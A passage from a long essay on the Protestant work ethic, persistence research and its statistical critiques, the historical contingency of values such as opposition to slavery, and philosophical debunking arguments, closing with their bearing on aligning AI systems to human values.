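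The unadjusted figures show a much smaller difference. Between 1377 and 1801, average density doubled from 32 to 64 people per square kilometre in counties with a Cistercian monastery and grew by 83 percent, from 29 to 53, in counties without one. Only eight counties had no Cistercian monastery, so the large estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustments and on a small comparison group.

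Cistercians also brought water-powered machinery and better farming methods, and Andersen and colleagues concede that these may explain some of the growth. They note that the two groups of counties diverged only after Henry VIII had closed the monasteries, which they think fits a slow change in values better than a technical advantage. But the gap opened between 1600 and 1801, when parts of England were industrializing for many other reasons. The researchers adjust for coal, but not for everything else that made some counties industrialize first.

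Population growth cannot show what people valued, so Andersen and colleagues turned to the European Values Study of 2008 to 2010, in which people chose the qualities children should learn at home. Among 32,358 people who had grown up in 242 European regions, those from regions with more Cistercian monasteries for their size were more likely to choose hard work. The link was stronger among Catholics, a useful check because their families are less likely to have picked up the value from Protestants. The link with thrift was too weak to distinguish from chance in the individual data, but somewhat clearer in regional averages.

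If this is right, Weber described a real attitude but dated its origin several centuries too late. The evidence is better for hard work than for thrift.

### The problem of neighbouring places

Studies that link a medieval monastery or a sixteenth-century conversion to a modern outcome belong to what economists call the persistence literature. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many of its results are much less certain than they look, because nearby places resemble one another.

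Suppose a researcher has data on 100 towns, 50 in the north and 50 in the south. The northern towns are Protestant and their residents get up early. If towns copy their neighbours in both religion and habits, the data may be closer to two pieces of evidence that Protestants are early risers, one from each region, than to 100. Two regions could easily differ in both religion and habits by accident.

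Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used 250 imaginary towns to demonstrate the problem. They gave each town a random "historical" number and an unrelated random "modern" number, arranged so that neighbouring towns had similar values. A test that works properly should find a significant link between the two numbers in about 5 percent of such trials, but the ordinary test found one in roughly 38 percent.

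In Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, simple adjustments for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects in 25 well-known studies by more than half. Conley and Kelly then applied a stricter method to 30 studies. They controlled flexibly for gradual geographical change and treated the data as a few large blocks instead of hundreds of independent places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 percent level.

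Becker and Woessmann's work on Prussia was among the 30. Conley and Kelly re-examined its link between Protestantism and literacy, on which the rest of the argument depends. The link held up under the simple adjustments, but under the stricter method the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.12, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear about 12 times in 100 if Protestantism had no effect on literacy. Using distance from Wittenberg does not solve the problem, because it is itself a geographical trend, and anything else that faded with distance from Saxony could produce the same pattern.

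There are good replies to this criticism. The estimated effect of Protestantism on literacy shrank by only about 17 percent, so the stricter method mainly widened the uncertainty around it. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any individual study, and that other calculations in the same papers may hold up better. They also accept that their method may make the margins of error wider than necessary. A defender of Becker and Woessmann could add that the Reformation spread from place to place, so removing every gradual change across the map also removes some of its genuine effects.

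The Cistercian study was not one of the 30, but its survey comparison has the same form. Andersen and colleagues control for country, latitude and longitude, which accounts for the simplest trends but not for the tendency of neighbouring regions to resemble each other. Van Hoorn and Maseland face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they have almost 150,000 respondents but only 15 historically Protestant societies, several of which are neighbours in northern Europe.

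### Differences between countries and generations

Schilpzand and de Jong (2021), in *Work ethic and economic development*, suggest that Weber credited religion with a work ethic that came from a stage of economic growth. On their account, people value hard work most when an economy is taking off and effort can visibly improve their lives. Effort seems pointless when almost everyone is poor and nothing changes, and people turn to other goals when most of them are comfortable.

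Researchers measured the work ethic by agreement with five statements, including "Work is a duty towards society" and "People who don't work turn lazy". About 207,000 people in 87 countries answered, and the average score was 3.71 out of 5. Ethiopia and Tanzania had the highest scores and Canada and New Zealand the lowest, which makes it hard to believe that a strong work ethic is what keeps a country rich.

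Schilpzand and de Jong then compared each person's score with average income and economic growth in their country during their first ten years. Their estimates imply that the work ethic peaks among people who grew up when income was around $2,300 a head. Those who grew up when it was $20,000 would score about 0.14 points lower, other things being equal. Faster economic growth during childhood was associated with a higher score.

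Being Protestant added only 0.018 points. The article describes this as a quarter of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is 0.77, so it is about 2 percent of one. This small advantage probably arose because the comparison group included people with no religion, who had the lowest scores. When Schilpzand and de Jong separated the religions, Catholics, Hindus and Muslims all scored higher than Protestants.

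Older people scored higher than younger ones. In the analysis that leaves out childhood income, a 65-year-old scores about 0.19 points above a 25-year-old of the same sex, education and employment status. This could mean that each generation cares less about work than the one before, or that people come to care more as they age. Controlling for childhood income does not settle the matter, because in most countries it has risen steadily with year of birth. Adding childhood income even switched the basic coefficient for age from negative to positive, a sign that the two are hard to separate in these data. The survey data end in 2017, so they don't cover any effects of the pandemic or capable AI on attitudes to work.

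### Origin, persistence and speed of change

Researchers can study persistence without relying on geographic comparisons by looking at the children of immigrants, whose families have left the place where the parents' values formed. Schilpzand and de Jong studied 2,115 people born in Europe to two immigrant parents. Those whose mothers had grown up during a period of fast growth in their home country had a stronger work ethic, though they had not lived through that growth themselves. The sample is small and the estimates are imprecise, but the results suggest that parents pass the work ethic on, at least to the next generation.

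The best evidence that the work ethic has persisted over centuries, rather than only decades, is the Cistercian survey result and van Hoorn and Maseland's finding about unemployment. The first may not withstand Kelly's objection. The second shows that historically Protestant societies differ from others today, but not when or why they began to. Neither is enough to conclude that a medieval or Reformation value has survived intact, but wide margins of error are compatible with a substantial effect, so it would also be rash to conclude that the value has vanished.

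The evidence on origins is more consistent. No study here shows that Protestantism was necessary for a strong work ethic, and several make that unlikely. Monks practised hard work and thrift long before Luther, and people of many faiths express support for hard work in modern surveys. Protestantism may still have strengthened the ethic or carried it to new groups, as Spenkuch's estimate of extra working hours suggests.

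Some parts of the work ethic seem to change faster than others. Agreement that work is a duty appears to shift within a generation or two as incomes rise, while the distress of losing a job still differs between societies with different religious pasts. Public justifications can change faster than either. In the early 1970s, the Malaysian politician Mahathir Mohamad described Malays as too easy-going to compete. In the 1980s he urged them to copy the work habits of Japan and South Korea, and by the 1990s he was presenting hard work and thrift as Islamic virtues. Schilpzand and de Jong, who describe these changes, doubt how far ordinary Malaysians shared his views, but anyone who had learned the country's values from his speeches would have had to revise their conclusions twice in about 20 years.

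## What it means for a value to be historically contingent

The work ethic probably did not need Protestantism, but it may still have needed factories, or rising incomes, or a good deal of luck.

How historically contingent a value is depends on how often people would end up holding it if history were rerun many times from some earlier date, with a few small changes. A value that people held in 95 of a hundred reruns would be hardly contingent, and one that they held in five would be very contingent. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a version of this thought experiment famous in 1989, when he asked what would evolve if someone replayed the tape of life. The philosopher William MacAskill applies it to morality in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

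Whether a value is historically contingent depends partly on how specifically one describes it. Crab-like bodies have evolved more than once, so something like a crab would probably evolve in many reruns of evolution, though no particular species of crab would. Similarly, if history were rerun, people would be more likely to look down on idlers than to believe God had called them to make shoes.

Whether a value counts as contingent also depends on which changes to history we allow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown remarked that in the crudest sense everything is contingent, since the world would look different if Napoleon's parents had never met. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) proposes a standard for imagined futures that also works for imagined pasts. A possibility is realistic if it fits what we know and has some positive support, such as a plausible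 mechanism or a precedent. A Europe in which Luther dies young easily meets this standard, but a world that recognises no good except the pleasure of scratching one's knees does not.

Counting reruns leaves out timing. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, therefore measure how much of a feature's expected duration is due to a particular event:

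contingency = (expected duration with the event − expected duration without it) / expected duration with the event

Suppose a campaign persuades a society to adopt a value, which then lasts 500 years. Without the campaign, the society would have had a 50% chance of adopting the value a century later and keeping it until the same end date, and a 50% chance of never adopting it. The expected duration without the campaign is half of 400 years, or 200, so the contingency is (500 − 200) / 500 = 0.6. If the society had been certain to adopt the value a century later, the contingency would be 0.2.

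### Chance, conditions and evolution

Some values depend on chance events. If Luther had died of plague at twenty, Europeans might never have heard of his doctrine of the calling.

Some values depend on material conditions, such as how people get their food or earn their wages. If history were rerun, these values would appear only where those conditions did, regardless of which people were alive. For example, if every society with factories comes to prize punctuality, then valuing punctuality depends on having factories rather than on a particular factory owner such as Josiah Wedgwood.

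Values can also depend on how humans evolved. Such values would appear in every rerun from 1500, because every rerun would contain human beings, but they might not appear in a rerun from five million years ago. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay in If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives empathy as an example. Early humans needed to predict what others would do, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. They could not fully separate the feelings they imagined from their own, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have tracked kinship exactly instead, and never developed a general kindness. The essay concludes that an AI has no such shortcut to caring about people, because it does not start with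 a humanlike brain. The essay offers the evolutionary story as a guess, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the details.

### Variation, arbitrariness and ease of change

Contingency and cultural variation can each occur without the other. Slavery is now illegal in every country, yet the consensus against it may be contingent. Foragers and farmers tend to disagree about hierarchy, but if their ways of life cause the disagreement, it would appear in nearly every rerun of history.

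A value is arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Opposition to slavery may be contingent, but there are excellent reasons for it. People in almost any rerun of history would probably respect tall leaders more than short ones, though there is little reason to.

Contingent values can also be hard to change. One set of estimates from the late 1990s puts the share of vegetarians at 34 percent in India and 3.6 percent in Brazil. MacAskill notes that other estimates show a smaller gap, but he thinks the difference has deep historical roots. A campaign would be unlikely to remove it in ten years. The belief that work is a duty seems to weaken within a generation or two as incomes rise. If this pattern is general, the belief changes easily, but it would change in much the same way every time history was rerun.

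### Morris on energy and values

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that material conditions determine values. In his account, people have obtained energy in three main ways, foraging, farming and burning fossil fuels, and each limits what kinds of society can succeed. Forager bands are small and own little, so they do best when members value equality and are willing to settle some disputes violently. Farming societies have to organise many people's labour, which favours hierarchy and less violence. Fossil-fuel societies favour equality again, and even less violence.

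Morris uses selection to explain how what is useful shapes what people believe. In *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) describes Morris's view that communities whose values suit farming are more likely to survive than those whose values do not, so nearly all farming societies eventually share the same values. In Morris's phrase, "each age gets the thought it needs". If he is right, many values are contingent on energy but depend very little on chance.

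The evidence is strongest for farmers. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and slavery was common in the early agricultural civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China. The fossil-fuel stage is harder to test because industry began in Britain and spread from there, so it is closer to one case than to several independent ones.

Morris's stages may also be too broad. The philosopher Aron Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, cites research on the plough, which takes more strength to use than other farming tools and so encouraged a sharper division of labour between men and women. Societies that traditionally relied on it still have more unequal gender norms. Here farmers with the same source of energy ended up with different values, and kept the difference long after most of them had stopped ploughing. (This research also links old practices to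 modern attitudes, so Kelly's warning about neighbouring places applies to it.)

*Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, Christine Korsgaard's (2015) reply to Morris in the same volume, distinguishes the values a society happens to hold, which she calls positive values, from real moral values, the ones people ought to hold. People who hold a value take it to be a real one. A peasant may believe he really owes his lord obedience. If he came to see that belief as nothing more than useful to a farming society, he might well stop obeying. Morris's theory explains why a value spread, but people could not hold the value for that reason.

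Korsgaard also suggests another reading of the history, in which people's capacity to value things may tend towards real moral values but the powerful can distort it. Farming gave kings and landlords the means to teach everyone else to obey, and this may have produced hierarchical values. Her account predicts the same sequence as Morris's, from equality to hierarchy and back, so the sequence is not evidence for one over the other. To choose between them, it would help to know whether hierarchical values made whole communities more likely to survive or only made their rulers more secure.

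### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main example of a moral change that depended on chance is the abolition of slavery, a practice that had been normal for most of recorded history. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began a campaign against the British slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery itself in 1833. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, of a hundred reruns of history that reach today's level of technology, between ten and ninety would still have at least 1 percent of the world's people in slavery (about 80 million people today). This range allows for anything from a 10 to a 90 percent chance of abolition, so his estimate mainly rules out the view that abolition was close to certain.

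He relies heavily on Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006), which argues that many eighteenth-century Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares them to people today who know that eating animals is cruel and still do it. The American Revolution mattered because it made the issue useful. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. After the war, Evangelicals could use abolition to make piety fashionable, Quakers to strengthen their identity, and Thomas Clarkson, who was 23 or 24, to make his name.

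Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. If the moment mattered most, other people would probably have taken advantage of it, and Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. If the activists mattered most, losing a few of them might have prevented the movement.

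Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) makes the best-known argument that economic forces ended slavery, claiming that Britain gave it up because the West Indian plantations were in decline and free-market ideas were on the rise. Economic historians have since found that the plantations were doing well. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Emancipation cost the government £20 million in cash payments to slaveowners, and British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

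These figures are strong evidence against Williams's explanation of why Britain acted when it did, but much weaker evidence that slavery would have survived to the present, because machines might eventually have made forced labour less useful. Brown replies that owners also wanted slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and luxuries, and for sexual exploitation. Industry and forced labour can also coexist, since Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers.

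Political change is a more serious candidate. Brown does not believe that economic development made abolition inevitable, but says the best case that it did would start with people who were rich enough to take part in politics, too poor to own slaves, and resentful of those who did. As more of them gained the vote, slaveholders would have found it harder to control governments. He gives no weight to the idea that wealth and education turn people against slavery, because the richest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. But none of those nations had mass secondary schooling or anything like modern incomes, so we cannot infer from them how either would have affected support for slavery.

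Brown's conclusions are also more modest than MacAskill's. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, a weaker claim than that it could have lasted until now. He told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century changes were very unlikely, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies only that they were inevitable and says he is not calling them "unlikely or highly contingent".

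Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral activists with abolition and neglects revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. MacAskill's endnotes do credit rebellions in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica with strengthening the British campaign, but the objection still makes abolition somewhat more likely, because slaves resisted throughout history and would have done so in every rerun of it. Winning was still very hard. Only the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, overthrew a major slave colony for good, and it did so during France's own revolution.

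### How a value lasts

An accident in the 1780s can matter today only if something has preserved its effects. Vallinder looks for such a mechanism in cultural evolution, the theory that ideas and habits spread, change and die out as people learn them from one another. People tend to copy the majority and those with prestige, and they pay more attention to some kinds of information than others.

Copying the majority can turn an accident into a lasting difference. Suppose each young person in a village asks three random elders whether idleness is shameful, and adopts the view that most of them hold. If a share *p* of the elders think it is, the share in the next generation will be

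p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the share starts at 60 percent, it rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and then 97 percent over five generations. In a neighbouring village where it starts at 40 percent, it falls to 3 percent over the same period. The villages need to differ only in the size of the original group, which one persuasive preacher could have changed.

Competition between groups can remove values that arose by accident. A group's values spread when it conquers its neighbours, outbreeds them, attracts their migrants or inspires them to imitate it. Vallinder cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that the number of Christians grew by about 40 percent a decade, from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, partly because they nursed each other through plagues and forbade the killing of baby girls. A value must survive this competition to persist, and it is contingent only if competition would not eventually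 have produced it.

Antislavery prevailed with a good deal of help from British power. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the most powerful country in the world, and it used diplomatic and naval pressure to make other countries give up the slave trade. That power owed little to the merits of abolition. Napoleon had restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, and if he had won, the proslavery side might have had the same advantage. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, and this part of the history supports him.

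### Evidence that could settle the question

Independent convergence is the most useful evidence on whether a value is contingent, because chance is unlikely to lead societies with no contact to the same value. Such societies converged on slavery but not on opposition to it. Brown holds that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, but a hundred national abolitions may still amount to only a few independent cases. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), an imaginary dialogue, raises a related doubt about the trend of Western values. By 1750, Europeans had been acquiring colonies for three centuries, and a philosopher who extrapolated from that would have expected more empire.

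Other reforms might provide separate evidence. If campaigns against several kinds of oppression had begun independently, they would probably have had a common cause. But Brown thinks the nineteenth-century women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery, so it cannot count as an independent case.

Near misses help show how much luck was involved in abolition. The British campaign stalled in the 1790s, when the French Revolution provoked a conservative backlash. It was clearly vulnerable, but it recovered from this serious setback. In China, Wang Mang abolished slavery in AD 17 and the Yongzheng Emperor reduced several forms of bondage in the 1720s, in both cases apparently to weaken powerful families. Rulers could therefore attack slavery for their own reasons, without a moral movement behind them. This suggests that laws against slavery may be less contingent than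 the belief that it is wrong.

Reversals are harder to interpret. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. The restoration shows that abolition could fail, and the second abolition suggests that pressure for it persisted, although by then some of that pressure came from Britain. Some values lose their moral weight and do not recover it. Hopster gives the example of illegitimate birth, which was a grave moral issue in England until the early twentieth century and now hardly matters there.

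### How contingent each part of the work ethic is

Pride in craft is probably the least contingent part. Vallinder argues that people generally tend to defer to skilled people in order to learn from them, which gives everyone a reason to become good at something. This would hold in almost any rerun of history that included human beings. The argument explains why people want others to admire their skill better than it explains why a carpenter sands the back of a drawer, where few people will see it, so it supports only moderate confidence.

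Time discipline depends mostly on material conditions. Once many people work together or sell their labour by the hour, employers have a reason to demand regular hours, and American employers demanded them of one group of newcomers after another. The habit would very likely recur wherever industry did. It is less certain that people would also come to feel that wasting an hour is shameful, because most industrial countries learned factory methods from earlier ones and are not independent cases.

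Thrift seems to depend on conditions too, since saving makes most sense where people can expect to keep what they save. Vallinder cites research showing that countries with more patient people tend to be richer and have more capital, which suggests that competition may favour thrift. But wealth may also make people patient. Most reruns of history would probably contain careful savers, but it is much less clear that those savers would regard saving as a virtue and not just as good sense.

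The idea that people should get what they deserve has a core that probably comes from evolution. Groups cooperate more easily when they punish members who do not contribute, and some resentment of freeloaders would probably appear in nearly every rerun of history. We can be fairly confident, though, that views about who counts as a freeloader could have developed differently. Anderson's progressive and conservative work ethics existed in the same country with the same factories. Class interests may explain who preferred which, but neither the economy nor human nature seems to have settled which would prevail.

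Duty is the hardest to classify. People of many religions support hard work, and support seems to be strongest where economies are taking off, so material conditions probably explain much of it. The belief that even the rich ought to work is more unusual, since landed elites in many farming societies treated leisure as a privilege of rank. Preachers who taught that work is a calling may have spread this belief, and people may have kept it by copying one another after the faith had faded. But merchants would have had their own reasons to look down on idle landlords even without the Reformation. The evidence does not strongly favour either explanation. A reasonable guess is that people would respect hard workers in most reruns of history, but would feel guilty about taking a week off in far fewer.

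## Whether a contingent origin counts against a value

A person who feels guilty about taking a week off, and then learns that she would not feel this way in most reruns of history, may wonder whether to go on taking the guilt seriously. Philosophers call the reasoning behind such a doubt a debunking argument. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We hold value V because of process P.
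2. P does not track whether V is worth holding.
3. So we should trust V less.

Roughly, a process tracks whether a value is worth holding if, had the value not been worth holding, the process would have led people to a different one. Contingency can be evidence for the second premise, though the argument does not mention it. If a small accident would have given people a different value without changing the merits of either, the merits probably did not determine which one people came to hold. This evidence is not conclusive, since opposition to slavery may be just as contingent and there are excellent reasons for it.

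### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false. Dale and Saad (2024) avoid it in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, using an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, and it is, since one species grows wild in north-west Australia. But he has lost his reason for holding it, and he should stop relying on it until he has checked.

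If he had already looked it up in a botany book, learning about the pill would hardly matter. A debunking argument therefore works only if V has no good support apart from P. This is easier to establish for beliefs about trees than for values, because there is no agreed reference for checking whether idleness is shameful.

### Oxford, Harvard and a 50 percent chance

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) worried in *Paradoxes of Conviction* about why he held one of his beliefs. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on more than meaning. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that the distinction existed. Cohen studied Quine's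 arguments carefully and rejected them, but he noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard accepted them. He concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Cohen had the same worry about his politics. He grew up in a communist family in working-class Jewish Montreal, and he imagined meeting an identical twin who had grown up in a moderate home and was untroubled by some inequality. Knowing that a different upbringing would have changed a belief does not always threaten it. Someone who would have believed in a flat earth if his parents had taught him to can still point to overwhelming evidence that the earth is round. The belief is threatened when people have to admit that the other side's grounds are as good as their own. Cohen argued that keeping the belief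 would then be irrational, but he found this conclusion so hard to accept that he was unsure whether his argument was sound.

The philosopher Roger White thinks that any reason for doubt in such cases comes from disagreement. On his view, someone in this position should be troubled that equally capable people believe the opposite, and the story about universities adds nothing. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would have a reason to doubt that opinion. This reply matters for values because a society may be most wrong about the things that nobody in it disputes.

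Vavova imagines an experiment to show when an origin should worry us. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leaves convinced that the therapy works. The researchers then tell her that half of the subjects saw hidden cues in the video that pushed them towards this conclusion whatever the data showed. They will not tell her which half she was in.

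Suppose that people who saw no cues read such data correctly 90 percent of the time, and that people who saw them do no better than chance. Her confidence should then fall from 0.9 to

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The subject's confidence that pet therapy works should probably fall a little further. The cues convinced everyone who saw them, while some of the other subjects may have remained doubtful, so her being convinced makes it more likely that she saw them. She cannot avoid this conclusion by arguing that she must have been lucky because pet therapy works and she believes it does. The experimenter could also have been influenced by hidden cues, but has no evidence of this and so need not lose any confidence.

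Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. Cohen had thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. Their students came out with opposite views, so at least one school was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He should therefore have become less confident. If Harvard's Quine had been mesmerising and Oxford's A. J. Ayer boring, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that Quine's students were swayed by his charisma.

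### Whether the argument would undermine every value

White objects that if people had to prove their upbringing was reliable before trusting anything it taught them, they would have nothing left to prove it with. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova's rule avoids this problem by requiring a positive reason to suspect error, and the mere lack of a guarantee is not such a reason.

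The rule is harder to apply to values than to beliefs about pet therapy, because people can only judge whether a process produces good values by using other values. A person who sets aside her conviction that idleness is shameful can still judge the work ethic by her views about health, fairness and honesty. If she sets aside her conviction that suffering is bad, she has much less to judge it by, and she may be unable to apply the rule.

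Vavova accepts this result for a person whose beliefs all rest on a single foundation. Awkwardly, the rule then never requires a fanatic who derives everything from one creed to doubt it, because he has no independent ground for doing so. The restriction still seems right. A critic can use debunking arguments against particular values, but not against all values at once, because that would also remove the standards the critic relies on.

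### Origins that support a value

Some origins make a value look better. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a simple community whose members see different things because they are in different places. Someone on a hill can spot a storm that people in the valley cannot, so everyone gains if people take care to get things right and tell others what they believe. But if people told the truth only when it benefited them, their neighbours could not rely on them. The community gets the benefit only if its members value truthfulness for its own sake. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) describes this as vindicating the intrinsic value of truth by way of its usefulness. Someone who learns that truthfulness arose this way has no reason to value it less.

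Genealogies like Williams's use fictional models of a heavily idealised society, as Smyth (2023) explains in *Purity and Practical Reason*. Queloz argues that such genealogies can avoid the genetic fallacy because they identify what a practice does for people now, given needs that they still have. If so, a genealogy supports a value only as long as the need lasts.

A similar story would support part of the work ethic. Any group that shares a harvest needs members who do their share when nobody is watching, and people still depend on colleagues to do the same. The story doesn't support the idea that someone who has done her share should feel guilty about a free week. A value can also be useful to a group without being good for everyone in it. On Morris's account, obedience to landlords was useful to farming societies.

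### Evolution and the existence of moral truths

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies the debunking argument to human values in general. Creatures that treated an action's danger as a reason to do it would have run off cliffs, while those that felt drawn to feed and protect their young left more descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured some basic tendencies in what creatures valued. Street does not claim that people inherit whole moral judgments, and accepts that culture, history and reflection also shaped what people value.

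Moral realists think some truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, so they have to explain how these truths relate to the evolution of our values. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth, and most of our values are probably wrong. If they are related because grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive, then realists are making a poor scientific claim. For example, parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, which explains parental love whether or not parents really ought to care.

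The evolutionary premise is itself in dispute. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the hypotheses that Street and Joyce both rely on. In an earlier paper, Dale defends a milder version in which people evolved biases that make them more inclined to adopt some moral beliefs than others.

Realists can also say that reflection has corrected what evolution got wrong. Street replies that people reflect by testing some values against others, and evolution influenced those too. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism differently, starting from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is true, evolution has given people a roughly correct starting point, because it made them seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, realists should expect widespread moral error anyway. Either way, Skarsaune argues, the dilemma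 gives realists no new worry. But this shows only that realism can survive the argument, and it is little help in deciding whether a particular value is correct.

Some people think that values are made by those who hold them. On this view, there is no independent truth that the process forming a value could miss. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody thinks less of a table manner after learning that customs could have developed differently, because etiquette consists only of customs. Street favours a view of this kind, in which a person's reasons depend on what she would value once she had made her judgments consistent.

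If values depend on our attitudes, a value's origin can still matter, because learning about it might change those attitudes. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up the belief if she understood how she came to hold it, her own attitudes count against it. Dale and Saad add that the claim that values depend on our attitudes could itself be true or false, and evolution might have misled us about that as well. So a realist should ask whether the process that produced a value was likely to find the truth, and someone who thinks people make their own values should ask whether those who hold a value would keep it once they knew its history.

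### Wants that fit poor options

Critics also sometimes object that people hold a value only because they had nothing better to choose from. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which the fox does not notice, from a deliberate effort to want less, such as a Stoic might make.

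The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or powerless for a long time often come to want only what seems possible, so surveys of their satisfaction make their lives look better than they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were an especially deprived group. This is only evidence about how people judge their own condition, but a similar adjustment could affect what they ask for.

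In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Only men could move up to better-paid jobs. Jayamma did not protest, and seemed to regard this as simply how things were. A system that learned values from her would find no wish for promotion.

A preference can be contingent without being adaptive. A rich man who loves opera because of a chance visit at sixteen has not adjusted his wants to limited options. And an adaptive preference need not be very contingent, since people with no hope of promotion might stop wanting it in nearly every rerun of history. The two objections also call for different evidence. Nobody can rerun history to test whether a preference is contingent, but an employer can test whether women's lack of interest in better jobs is adaptive by opening those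 jobs to them and seeing whether they apply.

Seeing whether a want changes when someone's options improve doesn't settle whether poor options caused it, because habits may outlast the conditions that produced them, and new options can create new wants. The test also requires judging which options are poor. Nussbaum does this with a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and some control over one's surroundings, which she thinks every society should secure for its members. Some critics find this paternalistic, but without some standard, nobody could distinguish a want that has shrunk to fit poor options from one that is simply modest.

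### A work ethic taught by employers

Suppose a young mill worker in 1830 believes lateness is a moral failing. She learned this from the mill's fines and from a Sunday school the mill owner helped fund. Is the origin of her belief a reason for her to trust it less?

The first premise is plausible in her case but much weaker as a claim about the work ethic in general, because the ethic is older than the mills and many workers may have kept the rules only to avoid fines. The second premise is strong. The owner profited from punctual workers, so he would have taught punctuality whether or not it was good for them. Her teachers may have been sincere and gained nothing, but that is less reassuring if the owner chose which schools to support.

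She should therefore trust the belief less and then check what else supports it. If she is late, other people may have to wait or do her work, which is a good reason to be punctual that does not depend on the owner. She will have more trouble finding a separate reason to be ashamed of an idle hour on her day off. She may feel miserable without work, as unemployed people in historically Protestant countries do to an unusual degree. That misery is not independent evidence for the value, because the training would have produced it even if the value were mistaken.

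Her belief may also be adaptive, if she came to admire mill work because it was the only work she could get. Schilpzand and de Jong found a link between richer childhoods and a weaker work ethic, which fits this idea but is weak evidence for it.

The same test applies to raters who recommend rest. Holiday companies profit when people believe they deserve a week off, and they spend heavily on telling them so. If a developer gave less weight to raters who recommend home repairs because employers had taught their grandparents to do so, the developer would also have to ask who taught the other raters to recommend rest.

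### Debunking arguments as a problem for AI alignment

Dale and Saad wrote that alignment research had not previously discussed evolutionary debunking arguments. They think these arguments matter even if unsound, because they can change how confident people should be in their values and can also change the values of an AI system that reads the arguments.

An engineer who accepts that evolution has left all human values hopelessly mistaken has nothing to align her system with. She could tell it to do whatever is truly right, but her reasons for choosing that instruction would also rest on a value judgment. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs. Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. If people look down on digital minds only because their ancestors had nothing to gain from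 cooperating with such things, that origin counts against ignoring digital minds' preferences.

Whether a contingent origin counts against a value still matters if developers align a system to human preferences instead of moral truth. People may want the system to consider where their values came from. If the system combines many people's preferences, someone has to decide whether to include those that come from debunked prejudices against outsiders.

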